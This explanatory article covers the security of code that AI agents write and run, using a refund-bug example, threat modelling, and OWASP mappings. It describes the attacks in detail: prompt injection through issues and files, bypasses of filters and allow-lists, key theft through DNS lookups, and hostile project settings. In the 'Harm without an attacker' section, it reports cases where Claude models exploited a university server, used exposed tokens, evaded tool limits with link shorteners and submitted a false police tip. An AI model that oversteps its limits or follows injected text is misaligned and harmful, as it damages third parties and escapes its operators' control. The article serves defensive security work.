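# Securing code that AI agents write and run

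## What changes when an AI agent runs the code it writes

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human input at each step. Many agents act mainly by writing code and running it immediately. A person asks for a result, such as a repaired program or a sales chart, and the agent writes a short script, runs it, reads the output and writes another. It often runs these scripts with the same access as the person who asked.

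Application security, the practice of preventing attacks on software and misuse of it, developed around a slower process in which people wrote code and other people checked it before it ran. Some of that practice still works for code that an agent writes and some does not, depending mostly on what happens to the code after its first run.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot run anything. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an engineering article from OpenAI, stresses that a model "using a tool" only proposes an action. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its instructions, runs the actions it proposes and returns the results.

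*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, which can take hundreds of rounds.

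The most general tool in the loop is the shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer. Through it, an agent can search files, fetch data from the internet, install software or start a program in nearly any language. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes an ordinary run. A developer types "fix the failing tests", and the agent may run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The agent chooses each command after seeing the output of the last one, so the same request can lead to different commands each time.

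The model does not always get the whole record, either. In OpenAI's hosted version, the model sets a limit on the output of each command, and the harness keeps the beginning and end and drops the middle. When a session outgrows the amount of text the model can take in at once, Claude Code replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may get lost, so a developer who typed "stay away from the live database" at the start cannot count on that instruction still being in the prompt later.

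Anything the harness adds to the prompt can affect the agent's next command, and some of that text was written by strangers. Prompt injection is text that makes an agent reading it follow an outsider's instructions. Ubl and Arora (2026), in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, describe an agent that reads a log file while investigating a billing fault. An attacker has planted commands in the file, disguised as a connection check, that would send the machine's access keys to an outside server. An injected instruction can spoil the answer of a chatbot that has no tools, but it can lead an agent that runs code to take any action the machine allows.

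### Throwaway code and kept code

Throwaway code is code that an agent writes and runs once to complete a task, and that nobody reviews or keeps, such as a script that counts duplicate rows or a command that renames two hundred files. Kept code becomes part of a product or system, like a corrected function in a payroll program. One session often produces both. Bolin notes that the main output of a software agent is often the code it writes or edits, and NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes a move towards agents that write and run throwaway scripts to do their tasks.

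Whether a program is temporary or kept code depends on how it is used, not on its text. A script written for one afternoon's work becomes kept code when somebody schedules it to run every night, and it then needs the checks that were skipped earlier.

Throwaway code can have permanent effects. A script that emails a customer list can't unsend those emails, as tianpan.co's *Single-Use Software* (2026) points out, and a one-off script that writes to a live database leaves rows that other systems may later treat as correct. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, so a user can reverse the edit, but it can't reverse changes to a database or another remote system. Single-use code can still leave something to audit, despite tianpan.co's claim that it leaves nothing. Claude Code, for example, saves every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's computer. But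 such a log records what has already happened, and nobody has to read it.

### Agents outside software development

Agents that aren't called coding agents can also write and run code. Ubl and Arora give the example of a customer support agent that looks up accounts by generating queries in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each query is a small program that runs on the database's machine and can return or change any data that its database account has access to.

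Several widely available products work this way. Microsoft's *Create a Fabric data agent* explains how a company can set up an assistant that takes a question like "What were our total sales in California in 2023?", generates a query and runs it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that Google was adding a feature that turns business users' questions into Python code and executes it. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* presents as a tool for knowledge work beyond coding, runs code and shell commands to produce spreadsheets and presentations. It can also turn a folder of receipts into an expense report, and the person who asked for the report may never learn that a program ran.

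Developers build agents that run their own code partly because these agents can handle many requests that no one built a specific tool for. They can also be cheaper. Passing the record of a two-hour sales meeting through the model could add 50,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), according to Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, which is about a common standard for connecting agents to other software. If the agent writes code that moves the data directly, most of that text never enters the prompt.

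These products differ a good deal in what their code can do. Microsoft lets its data agent read data but blocks any query that would add, change or delete it. Cowork's code runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, which protects the user's computer, but Anthropic says this isolation does not change what the agent can do through the access a user has granted. So a company listing the places where agents run code has to look at what each product does, and the list may include the finance team's reporting assistant.

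### Whose access the code uses

Code needs permission to do most useful things, and four terms describe how it gets that permission.

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who or what is making a request. For example, a developer's laptop can use a key file instead of a typed password to log in to a code-hosting site.

Authentication checks who or what is making a request, as when a bank's website asks a customer for a password and a code from their phone. Authorization determines what that customer, employee or program is allowed to do. For example, the bank customer may see their own account and nobody else's. People easily confuse the two, and the mistake is serious when an agent is involved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew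 it so it can keep working. The credential is valid, and the vendor and the amount may both be within the limits, but the renewal falls outside the task because it commits the company to a contract that nobody asked for.

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. For example, a calendar assistant should see only its user's meetings. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, cites a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings as a typical failure.

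Coding agents tend to start with much more access than the principle of least privilege allows. The harness usually runs as the user who started it, so its commands have that user's access. NVIDIA describes coding agents as running with the same permissions as the user, and Anthropic tells users that Claude Code can run any command they could run themselves. Fixing one bug requires very little of the access a developer has for a year's work.

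### What application security assumed

Written policies often reflect the older model, in which code is checked before release, the point at which software goes into use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises its advice around the software development life cycle, the process by which people design, create and maintain software. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft of that advice, lists reducing the number of vulnerabilities in released software among its main aims. Stanford University IT's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews Policy*, which covers systems that handle payment cards, requires someone other than the author to review each change. The card industry's own rule, reproduced in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, adds management approval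 before release. Automated scanners fit this model too, since they typically start when a developer saves a change to the repository, the shared store of a project's code and its history.

Once released, a conventional program runs under its own account, with access that administrators chose, and follows paths its developers defined. A conventional invoice program would have stopped at the lapsed subscription because no rule covered it.

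In practice, developers have long run their own unreviewed scripts with their own passwords, and the card industry's rule applies only where a company reviews code by hand. But a developer who wrote a one-off script had some idea of what it would do. The developer has no such knowledge of a script an agent writes, and a stranger's bug report can lead the agent to rewrite it partway through the job.

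| Traditional assumption | Throwaway code | Kept code |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes the code | Fails | Fails for a growing share |
| Others review and scan it before it runs | Fails | Holds for the released version, if the team enforces it; fails while the agent is working |
| It runs under a fixed identity of its own | Usually fails, since it borrows the user's | Holds after release; usually fails while the agent is working |
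| It follows paths its developers chose | Fails, since the model picks each next step | Holds after release |

The entries for kept code are less obvious. An agent tests its changes by running them, so code that will later get a careful review has already run several times, with the developer's access, before a reviewer opens it. NVIDIA treats this as inherent in the work because the agent has to execute code to see whether it is right. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) notes that, as a result, an agent may generate and execute malicious code almost simultaneously. Review before release protects the customers who will use the product, but not the machine the agent was working on.

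Code review is changing too. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Several agents review each proposed change, while people review only regulated or truly critical code and check a sample of the automated approvals. Anthropic sells these tools, so it is an early case and perhaps an extreme one. The rule that someone other than the author must review a change was written for people, and it is unclear what it requires when one copy of a model reviews code that another copy wrote. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) warns that a reviewer, human or AI, who relies on the same materials as the agent may inherit its blind spots, and recommends treating agent-written software as possibly compromised until independent evidence clears it. Clinton is more hopeful, arguing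 that many reviewers with narrow, separate jobs do not share blind spots.

### An example: the wrong refund total

In this example, a company's billing service, which charges customers and pays refunds, shows some customers the wrong refund total. One customer posts a bug report, called an issue, on the company's public web page for reporting bugs, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the problem. The agent then does the following.

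1. It reads the repository and the public issue.
2. It installs a package, a bundle of ready-made code that other people wrote and published.
3. It writes and runs a short script that reads the refunds table in a test database, a separate copy that developers use so that their experiments do not touch live records.
4. It edits the calculation, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change awaiting review.

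The corrected calculation will be kept, while the script is throwaway code. The issue brings text written by a stranger into the prompt, and the package brings code written by strangers onto the machine. Running the script requires a credential for the test database, and opening the pull request requires one for the repository.

Under least privilege, the agent would get read access to the repository, the issue and one table, along with a way to download the package and permission to propose a change. It doesn't need to alter the refunds table, reach the live database or approve its own work. OpenAI sets similar limits in a similar case, where a coding agent fixing a bug may inspect the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request but may not put code into production.

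If the developer simply starts the agent on a laptop, those limits may all be absent, and the agent's commands run with the developer's access. The colleague who later reviews the pull request sees the changed lines of the calculation and perhaps a new package name in a list, but not the script, what it read, or what the package did when it was installed.

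## Mapping what the code can reach and what can go wrong

In the refund example, the agent could end up with far more access than its task needed. Before starting the agent, a developer can work out how much that matters by writing a threat model, a short account of who or what could make a system misbehave, what damage would follow and what would stop it. Engineers wrote threat models long before agents existed. In *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, an article about the 2026 Black Hat security conference, Wysopal repeatedly asks where untrusted data enters, what authority a component has, which boundary controls a sensitive operation, and how anyone knows that the control worked.

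### Building the threat model

The developer starts by listing everything that can influence the agent, including the user's request, the harness's standing instructions, the project's files, any web page the agent opens and the output of every command it runs. For each one, the developer notes who can write to it. In the refund example, colleagues write the repository, strangers write the package, and anyone on the internet can write the issue.

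Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two easily missed influences on agents. Some agents save notes for later sessions, so a misleading sentence in a document can affect an agent's work long after any scan of that document. A tool that runs on another company's servers can also change after the user has approved it, and its output goes straight into the prompt.

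The next step is to list what the agent's code can read, change and contact, which OpenAI's August 2026 guide calls the reachable surface. It is safer to build this list from the credentials and network connections on the machine than from the harness's list of tools, because those tools include a shell. Even if the agent's email tool always asks for approval, a script run in the shell can contact a mail server directly. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted outbound network access can bypass the controls on other tools. It also recommends reviewing capabilities in combination, since an agent that can read customer records and send messages outside the company can leak those records.

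The last task is to find the worst thing the agent could finish before an independent decision stops it. OpenAI calls this the maximum completed effect. A decision is independent if it stays in force when the agent is mistaken or manipulated, such as a database's refusal to accept changes from a read-only account, or a colleague's required approval before a change goes live. A prompt instruction to leave the live database alone is not independent, because the agent may lose or override it.

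OpenAI uses "effective blast radius" to mean the harm still possible after security controls have been enforced, including harm that would need a person to carelessly approve an action. The maximum completed effect is narrower and counts only what the agent can finish alone. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't send a bad one by itself, but it has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore recommends looking hardest at outcomes that are irreversible, costly, regulated or difficult to detect afterwards.

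The table below applies these terms to two versions of the refund example.

| | Agent started on the developer's laptop | Agent limited to what the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| What can influence it | The request, the public issue, the repository, the package, the output of each command | The same |
| Reachable surface: read | Every file the developer can open, including key files; the test database; the live database, if the developer has access | The repository, the issue, the refunds table in the test database |
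| Reachable surface: change | The developer's files, and any database or repository the developer can write to | Its own working copy of the code, and a pull request |
| Reachable surface: contact | Any internet address, and the company's internal systems | The test database, the code-hosting site, the package site |
| Effective blast radius | Leaked keys and customer records, altered live refunds, damage to unrelated projects | A harmful change that a reviewer accepts; a leak of code or test records through the permitted sites |
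| Maximum completed effect | Sending customer records to a stranger, or altering live refunds | Leaking code or test records through the permitted sites |
| Independent decisions that prevent worse | None, unless the live systems set their own limits | The read-only database account, the network rules, the reviewer who must approve the pull request |

The first row is identical in both columns. Limiting the agent's access makes a hostile issue less damaging, but the agent still reads it.

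Some risk also remains in the right-hand column. An agent that may open a pull request can put anything it has read into the description, and even a request to download a package sends some information to the site that receives it. How much this matters depends on what the test database contains. If it holds copies of real customer records, leaking them is a privacy breach, and replacing them with invented records would reduce the harm without any change to the agent.

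A threat model goes out of date. OpenAI notes that an update may give a read-only connection the ability to write, and advises teams to block new write actions until the owner has reviewed them. For a large system, OpenAI suggests modelling the parts separately, starting with the credentials, the environment where the agent runs, the points that enforce policy, and the tools.

Knowing how such systems have failed makes the lists easier to fill in. The following cases show four kinds of failure, and in each a boundary that the designers relied on was missing or in the wrong place.

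### Outside text turned into code

An agent that writes code from a request may write code that an attacker wants. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's security testers found this flaw in an internal data-analysis system. The system used a third-party library, PandasAI, to have a model turn plain-language questions into Python code, which the application then ran.

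The library filtered the generated code to remove risky operations. The testers wrote questions that led the model to return code of their choosing. That code got past the filter by reaching dangerous functions through other libraries that the permitted ones had loaded. The testers could then run any command on the machine that hosted the application. This is called remote code execution, and it exposed whatever the application could access.

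No boundary separated the generated code from the application. Both ran in the same place with the same access, so the filter was the only protection. Such a filter checks code against patterns someone thought of in advance, but a programming language has more ways to do the same thing than anyone can list.

The history of the fixes supports NVIDIA's view that filtering cannot be the main defence. An outside researcher publicly reported the original problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported further problems in June 2024, and the maintainers released a first set of fixes in July. On 20 November they confirmed that the fixes dealt with the original demonstration, and five days later NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that got past the fixes. The flaw was added to the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities as CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025.

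The maintainers eventually added two more defences. One uses a language model to judge whether generated code is safe, but NVIDIA expects that attackers can get around this too. The other is an extension that lets developers run the code in a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. NVIDIA considers the container the real fix because it limits the damage even when hostile code runs. But developers have to adopt the extension, so an application that uses the library without it may still depend on the filter.

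This was a test, and NVIDIA does not report any attack on the system. The test is strong evidence that filters fail, but it doesn't measure how well containers hold up. The testers typed the hostile text into the question box themselves, whereas in the refund example the developer asks an honest question and the hostile text could come from the public issue.

### Project files that run when a folder is opened

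Code in a repository can also run without the model being involved. Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file inside the project folder, so everyone on a team gets the same set-up when they copy the project. Anyone who can change the project can therefore change those settings. In *Caught in the Hook*, a report from the security company Check Point, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) found three ways to abuse this.

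One used hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed points in a session. Teams use them to reformat code after each edit, for example. Donenfeld and Vanunu added a harmless hook to a test project, set to run when a session started. When they opened the project, Claude Code asked whether they trusted the folder, in a message about executing files "with your permission". They agreed, and the hook ran at once, without the separate approval that Claude Code normally requests before running a command.

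After Anthropic improved the message, the researchers found that a project's settings could approve connections to outside tools in advance. Claude Code starts some of these tools by running a command, and the command in their test project ran before they could read the message.

The last flaw was that Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust question, to an address that the project's settings could change. Each request contained the user's API key, the credential for Anthropic's paid service, so a hostile project could have sent the key to an attacker.

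These flaws exposed the developer's machine and everything the developer could access from it, along with the key. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that the key also gave access beyond the machine, letting someone who held it read, add and delete files in a workspace shared by a whole team. Users needed to decide whether to trust the project before anything in it took effect, but Claude Code's prompt appeared too late or described too little of what agreeing would allow.

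Anthropic fixed all three flaws before Check Point published its findings in February 2026. Claude Code now starts the outside tools only after the user approves, and sends no requests before the user answers the trust question. The tool flaw is CVE-2025-59536 and the key theft is CVE-2026-21852. TechRadar's *Security experts flag multiple issues in Claude Code* gives their severity scores as 8.7 and 5.3 out of 10. A company whose teams share workspaces should probably treat the key theft as more serious than its score suggests.

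The fix for hooks is weaker than the other two because it only makes the warning clearer. Protection still depends on a person reading the warning and judging the project correctly. Anthropic told the researchers that it planned further controls.

A threat model should list settings files separately from the text that an agent reads. Here the harness ran the commands itself, so a model that ignored every injected instruction would not have helped. Donenfeld and Vanunu name three ways a hostile settings file could reach a developer: a pull request that also contains useful changes, an attractive free project, and a colleague's compromised account. They add that developers tend to see such files as background information and rarely review them as carefully as code. In the refund example, a bad settings file could take effect before the agent read the issue.

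### Theft or misuse of credentials

A build system automatically runs jobs, such as tests, when something happens in a repository. These jobs often have credentials for the repository and other services. Some companies now use agents in these jobs to sort incoming issues, and almost anyone can open an issue on a public repository. The agent then reads text from strangers on a machine that holds the company's credentials, and it runs commands without anyone approving them.

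Elad Meged of the security company Novee tested this arrangement on the companies that make the agents. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that he stole secrets from the build systems of Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own repositories, with the agents in their default configurations. Meged described the attacks at Black Hat in August 2026, and *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on the talk, explains what went wrong at each company.

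Anthropic's harness approved some commands in advance and screened the text of each with 23 checks. Meged found a command that looked harmless as text but started another program, which exposed the job's secrets. Anthropic responded by removing most shell commands. Meged then found that the agent could still read files outside the project, and Anthropic first answered that this was outside its threat model. He then used the same weakness to extract secrets, and Anthropic closed the route he had used to get them out. Finally, he leaked them through requests to a website that the harness allowed without asking for approval. Anthropic made three fixes in about three months. Its threat model was wrong to exclude file reads, because a file outside the project can hold keys.

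Google had removed the secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands, but the agent could still read them from another process on the same machine. This let an outsider change a repository that has more than 100,000 stars (user bookmarks) and whose code a great many people install. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. In response, Google redesigned how its agent decides what to trust.

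OpenAI divided the work between two agents as a precaution. One read the stranger's issue and classified it, and the other held the credential and applied the label. An ordinary program checked the classification before passing it on. But both agents worked in the same folder, so the first could leave a file that the second would read as its own instructions. OpenAI fixed this by running the agents in separate jobs with separate copies of the project, making the sandbox read-only and protecting the instruction file.

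In all three cases, one component labelled something as safe and another, with more power, acted on the label. For example, the harness approved a command because its text looked harmless, and Google treated secrets as hidden because one process could no longer see them. The agents used valid credentials on behalf of a stranger, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Meged advises listing everything a product describes as read-only, restricted or pre-approved, then finding which component relies on that description and how much authority it has. He also recommends reading the default settings as well as the documentation, because the assumptions may be built into the product.

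These were a researcher's demonstrations, but *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that real attackers had exploited variants of these misconfigurations before the article appeared in June. The article describes a related flaw that RyotaK found in the way Claude Code runs in build systems. Anyone who used the vendors' default configurations could have the same weaknesses, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, and SC Media reports that Novee found similar set-ups in more than 100 public repositories.

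SC Media also reports Novee's advice to limit what the credentials in these jobs can do. If the company in the refund example started an agent automatically for every new issue, the most an attack could do would be whatever the job's credentials allowed. A job that only sorts issues needs permission to read an issue and add a label. With a credential limited to that, a successful attack would produce some wrong labels.

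### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also do harm when nobody has tampered with it. Anthropic argued in its submission to NIST that existing security guidance has no category for this. In one of its examples, an agent without email access discovers that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In another, an agent without access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. Both agents pursue the user's goal with access they were given, without any malfunction.

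NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident centres on events that occur "without lawful authority", and the seven examples in its incident guidance all begin with an attacker. A security team that follows this guidance will watch for stolen passwords and unusual network traffic, but it could easily miss an agent that uses a valid credential to do the wrong thing.

In the salary example, an agent could work out the salaries while finishing some other task, whereas a curious employee would have to set out to learn them. It is still reasonable to call the example an ordinary failure of access control, because the company left offer letters where the agent could read them, and an employee could have made the same calculation. Anthropic also sells agents, and may prefer a description in which nothing is broken. Tighter access would help with both agents and employees.

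Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes real cases. While testing and using its own models, the company found four kinds of unintended action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
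- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the model's own web tool.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that when a university's public analysis tool returned an error during one test, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and complete the calculation. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from a settings file that a local government's map sent to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

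The description of an agent working within its permissions fits some of these cases better than others. It fits the police tip well, because the form was open to everyone and the instructions did not forbid using it. It fits the university's server less well, because Anthropic's set-up allowed Claude to send the requests, but the university had not agreed to let anyone run commands on its machine. When Claude used link shorteners, it was avoiding a limit that Anthropic itself had set. It is therefore useful to check both what an agent's own environment allows and what the owner of the other system has agreed to.

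The cases exposed other organisations' servers, forms and data, including those of US government agencies. As far as Anthropic knows, its own systems and customer data were not involved. The test environment had no boundary separating it from the live internet. Anthropic had relied on instructions to keep Claude's behaviour acceptable, and those instructions left gaps.

Anthropic described the real-world effects as minimal, and the police system marked the false tip as spam. The police still objected to a machine inventing evidence about a homicide, and to waiting two months before anyone told them. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than incidents it disclosed in July and September. After those incidents, it reported that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was operating on the real internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions in the narrow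 pursuit of a task. Threat modelling therefore shouldn't rely on an agent behaving more carefully on a live system, since the agent may not recognise that the system is live.

Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its safeguards work reliably. It has also restricted its web tools and added measures that detect and block behaviour of this kind. Those measures blocked every reported case in Anthropic's tests, which is encouraging, although the company already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic is also correcting or removing training exercises that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. Search Engine Journal notes that the report announces no change to web access in customer products, so a company that runs these agents has to set its own limits.

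Many of the cases began with an unclear or impossible task, which is common in ordinary work. Suppose the test database in the refund example doesn't contain the customer whose total is wrong. The agent might find the live database's password in a settings file, look up the customer there, and even correct the refund. It would then have changed a customer's record without anyone deciding that it should, even though the request was reasonable and nobody had attacked the company.

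### How the four kinds relate to the OWASP list

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks for agents, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, most with a real incident as an example. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Security teams and suppliers may use these numbers, so it is useful to know which ones the four kinds of failure fall under.

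| Kind of failure | Closest OWASP entries | How it could occur in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text turned into code | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) | The issue contains hidden instructions, and the agent writes them into its script |
| Project files that run when a folder is opened | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) | Someone adds a hook to the repository's settings, and it runs when the developer starts the agent |
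| Theft or misuse of credentials | Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | The agent's script reads the developer's key file and sends it to a stranger |
| Harm without an attacker | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02), Rogue Agents (ASI10) | The agent finds the live database's password and changes a refund |

Harm without an attacker is the hardest to classify. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises ASI02 as misuse of legitimate tools caused by ambiguous prompts, excessive access or poisoned inputs, and the first two causes need no attacker. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe ASI10 as covering misalignment and self-directed action, which would include Claude's behaviour on the university's server. But Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, a security vendor's handbook, defines ASI10's rogue agents as compromised or malicious ones. A team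 using that definition could leave out the harm Anthropic described to NIST.

A single incident can also fall under several entries. Meged's attacks began with a hostile issue (ASI01), in some cases ran unintended commands (ASI05), took credentials (ASI03) and could have reached everyone who installed the affected software (ASI04, which also covers malicious packages and plug-ins). So it makes more sense to follow each path from an untrusted input to its worst effect, then use the OWASP list to look for paths the team has missed.

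Four OWASP entries have no row in the table. Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) belongs with the influences on the agent, and its effects can appear much later. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) and Cascading Failures (ASI08) concern problems that spread between agents and systems, and OpenAI's two agents with a shared folder come close to ASI07. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) covers people who approve a harmful action because the agent explained it convincingly. If the colleague who reviews the refund change reads only the agent's description of it, the team shouldn't count the approval as an independent decision when calculating the maximum completed effect.

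## Whether access controls for data are enough for running code

In the refund example, the agent with limited access was safer mainly because other systems would refuse its requests. The test database rejected changes from a read-only account, and the repository rejected any change that a reviewer had not approved. In these resource-side checks, the system that holds the data or carries out the action decides whether to allow a request. Most companies already have many such checks, so a manager could reasonably ask whether running code needs its own controls, and what harm a script can still do if every table, file and service checks who is making each request.

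Whether access controls for data are enough for running code depends on what a script can do without using the systems that enforce them, and on what it can do by using two of those systems in turn.

### The case for relying on existing controls

A script can change a refund only by sending a request to the database, which applies the same rules whether a person, a conventional program or an agent wrote the request. If the script's account has read-only access, the change fails, even if instructions in a stranger's bug report have taken control of the agent. A defence that relies on the model's judgement cannot be as reliable. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model correctly refuses unauthorised requests 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%.

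Many failures also come from neglecting controls that already exist. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, told NIST that current AI practice often violates basic security principles.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies took a similar position in their May 2026 guidance. They advise organisations to handle agents within established cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are still IT systems and face many of the same threats. They also want those frameworks applied strictly. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a customer support agent broad access when the agent starts up, and the agent keeps relying on those initial approvals. An attacker who takes over a scheduling add-on can then use account-management functions, and from there reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking identity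 and permission again at every request.

When NIST asked for comments on agent security, the most common position was to extend existing frameworks, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, which summarizes more than 80 replies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-5, reports wide agreement that fundamental security principles remain relevant but need adapting. NIST is also interested in a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents, which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*.

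These replies are useful for showing what the industry would accept, but many of the companies would have to comply with any new rules. Whether the old controls are enough is a technical question, and they might fall short in four places.

### Effects that no resource-side check covers

Some of what a script does never reaches a system with useful rules. When a script opens a local file, the operating system checks the user account, and a script on a developer's laptop runs under the developer's account. The operating system will therefore let it delete a week of unsaved work on another project or read a key file.

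Access controls leave a bigger gap when code sends data out. If a script posts customer records to an attacker's server, that server will accept them. No company system has to approve the transfer unless the company controls egress, the network traffic leaving the place where the code runs.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Claude Code that used this gap. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then run ping, a command that tests whether another machine responds. The harness mistakenly allowed ping without approval. Before ping contacts a machine, the computer looks up the machine's address by name. The agent put the keys into the name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker.

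In another of their cases, a web page led the coding agent Devin to start a web server that exposed all its files, and then to make the server public with a tool meant for testing. Devin could already open every one of those files.

Similarly, a script with a faulty loop can tie up a machine or run up a large cloud bill without touching a protected record. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents that keep replanning and handing work to each other until they strain the system, and recommend limiting how much computing power each agent can use. An access list normally records whether an account may use a service, so somebody has to set limits on the amount separately.

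A defender of existing controls could correctly reply that the disk, the network and the processor are resources too, and that a company should put checks on them. But a rule about which addresses a script may contact is already a control on running code, so part of the disagreement is about what to call these rules.

### Two permitted actions that combine into a leak

Suppose the refunds table contains real customer records, and the company has set the agent's permissions carefully. The agent's database account can read that table and nothing else. Its account on the code-hosting site can comment on issues, because the developer wants it to tell the customer when the fix is ready. The agent reads forty rows to find the fault, then posts an explanation on the public issue that includes three of the rows as an example, exposing customers' names and refund amounts.

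The database correctly allowed the read and the code-hosting site correctly allowed the comment, but neither system had information about the other's decision. This leak did not require an attacker, although a stranger could try to cause the same leak by asking in the issue for a few sample rows.

Here the company could remove the permission to comment and let the developer reply by hand. But many useful tasks involve reading something private and then writing somewhere less private. According to OpenAI, a policy that lets an agent analyse customer records is incomplete unless the agent's runtime environment also limits where the data can go.

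*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) distinguishes controlling access to data from confinement, which means running a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. According to Lampson, designers of protection systems usually concentrated on protecting data from unauthorised access and programs from unauthorised execution, and knew how to solve those problems well enough. Confinement was a further problem because a program authorised to read data might still leak it.

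Lampson also noticed that data can leak through legitimate channels. For example, if a service sends its owner a bill for each use, the bill can carry information about the customer. The comment on the public issue is another such channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, so a company should expect to restrict the routes out but should not count on closing them all.

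Attackers can combine actions that are each permitted. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. A public issue led the agent to an attacker's page, which contained instructions to open the settings of another site where the user was already logged in, copy the user's personal details and paste them into a text box. Access controls would allow these actions, because users may open their own settings and anyone may type into a text box.

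The same authors examine 11 attacks and conclude that information flowed where it should not have in all of them, and that only about half also violated least privilege. They chose the cases, so the proportion may not hold for attacks in general, but several of these attacks would probably have worked even if permissions had been tightened.

### Whose authority the code uses

When a developer's script connects to a database, it usually finds and uses the developer's saved password. This is ambient authority, meaning access that a program has because of where it runs and which user it runs as, without having to request it. Ambient authority speeds up a developer's work, but it also lets a script use any credential on the laptop as easily as the one its task requires.

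Unix-like operating systems, including macOS and Linux, have a permission for running a file, separate from those for reading and changing it. This permission only controls whether a user may start a particular file as a program. Once the program starts, it normally gets all of the user's access. The permission is also easy to get around. Anyone who can read a script can pass it to an interpreter, the program that runs scripts in a language such as Python. An agent owns the scripts it writes, so it can mark them as runnable.

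Databases offer a more useful precedent. Many can store procedures, which are small programs that users run by name, and a procedure's creator can often choose whose access rights it runs with.

A company can let an agent run a procedure that executes with its owner's rights and returns one customer's refund total, without letting the agent read the refunds table. This is a good way to narrow access unless the procedure builds its query from text the caller supplies, because a caller can then write a query that runs with the owner's access.

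A procedure that runs with its caller's rights can do no more than the caller could. But if an administrator runs a procedure that somebody else wrote, that person's code runs with the administrator's access. A throwaway script that an agent runs on a developer's laptop has the same weakness, because it runs with the developer's access but was written by a model that a stranger may have influenced.

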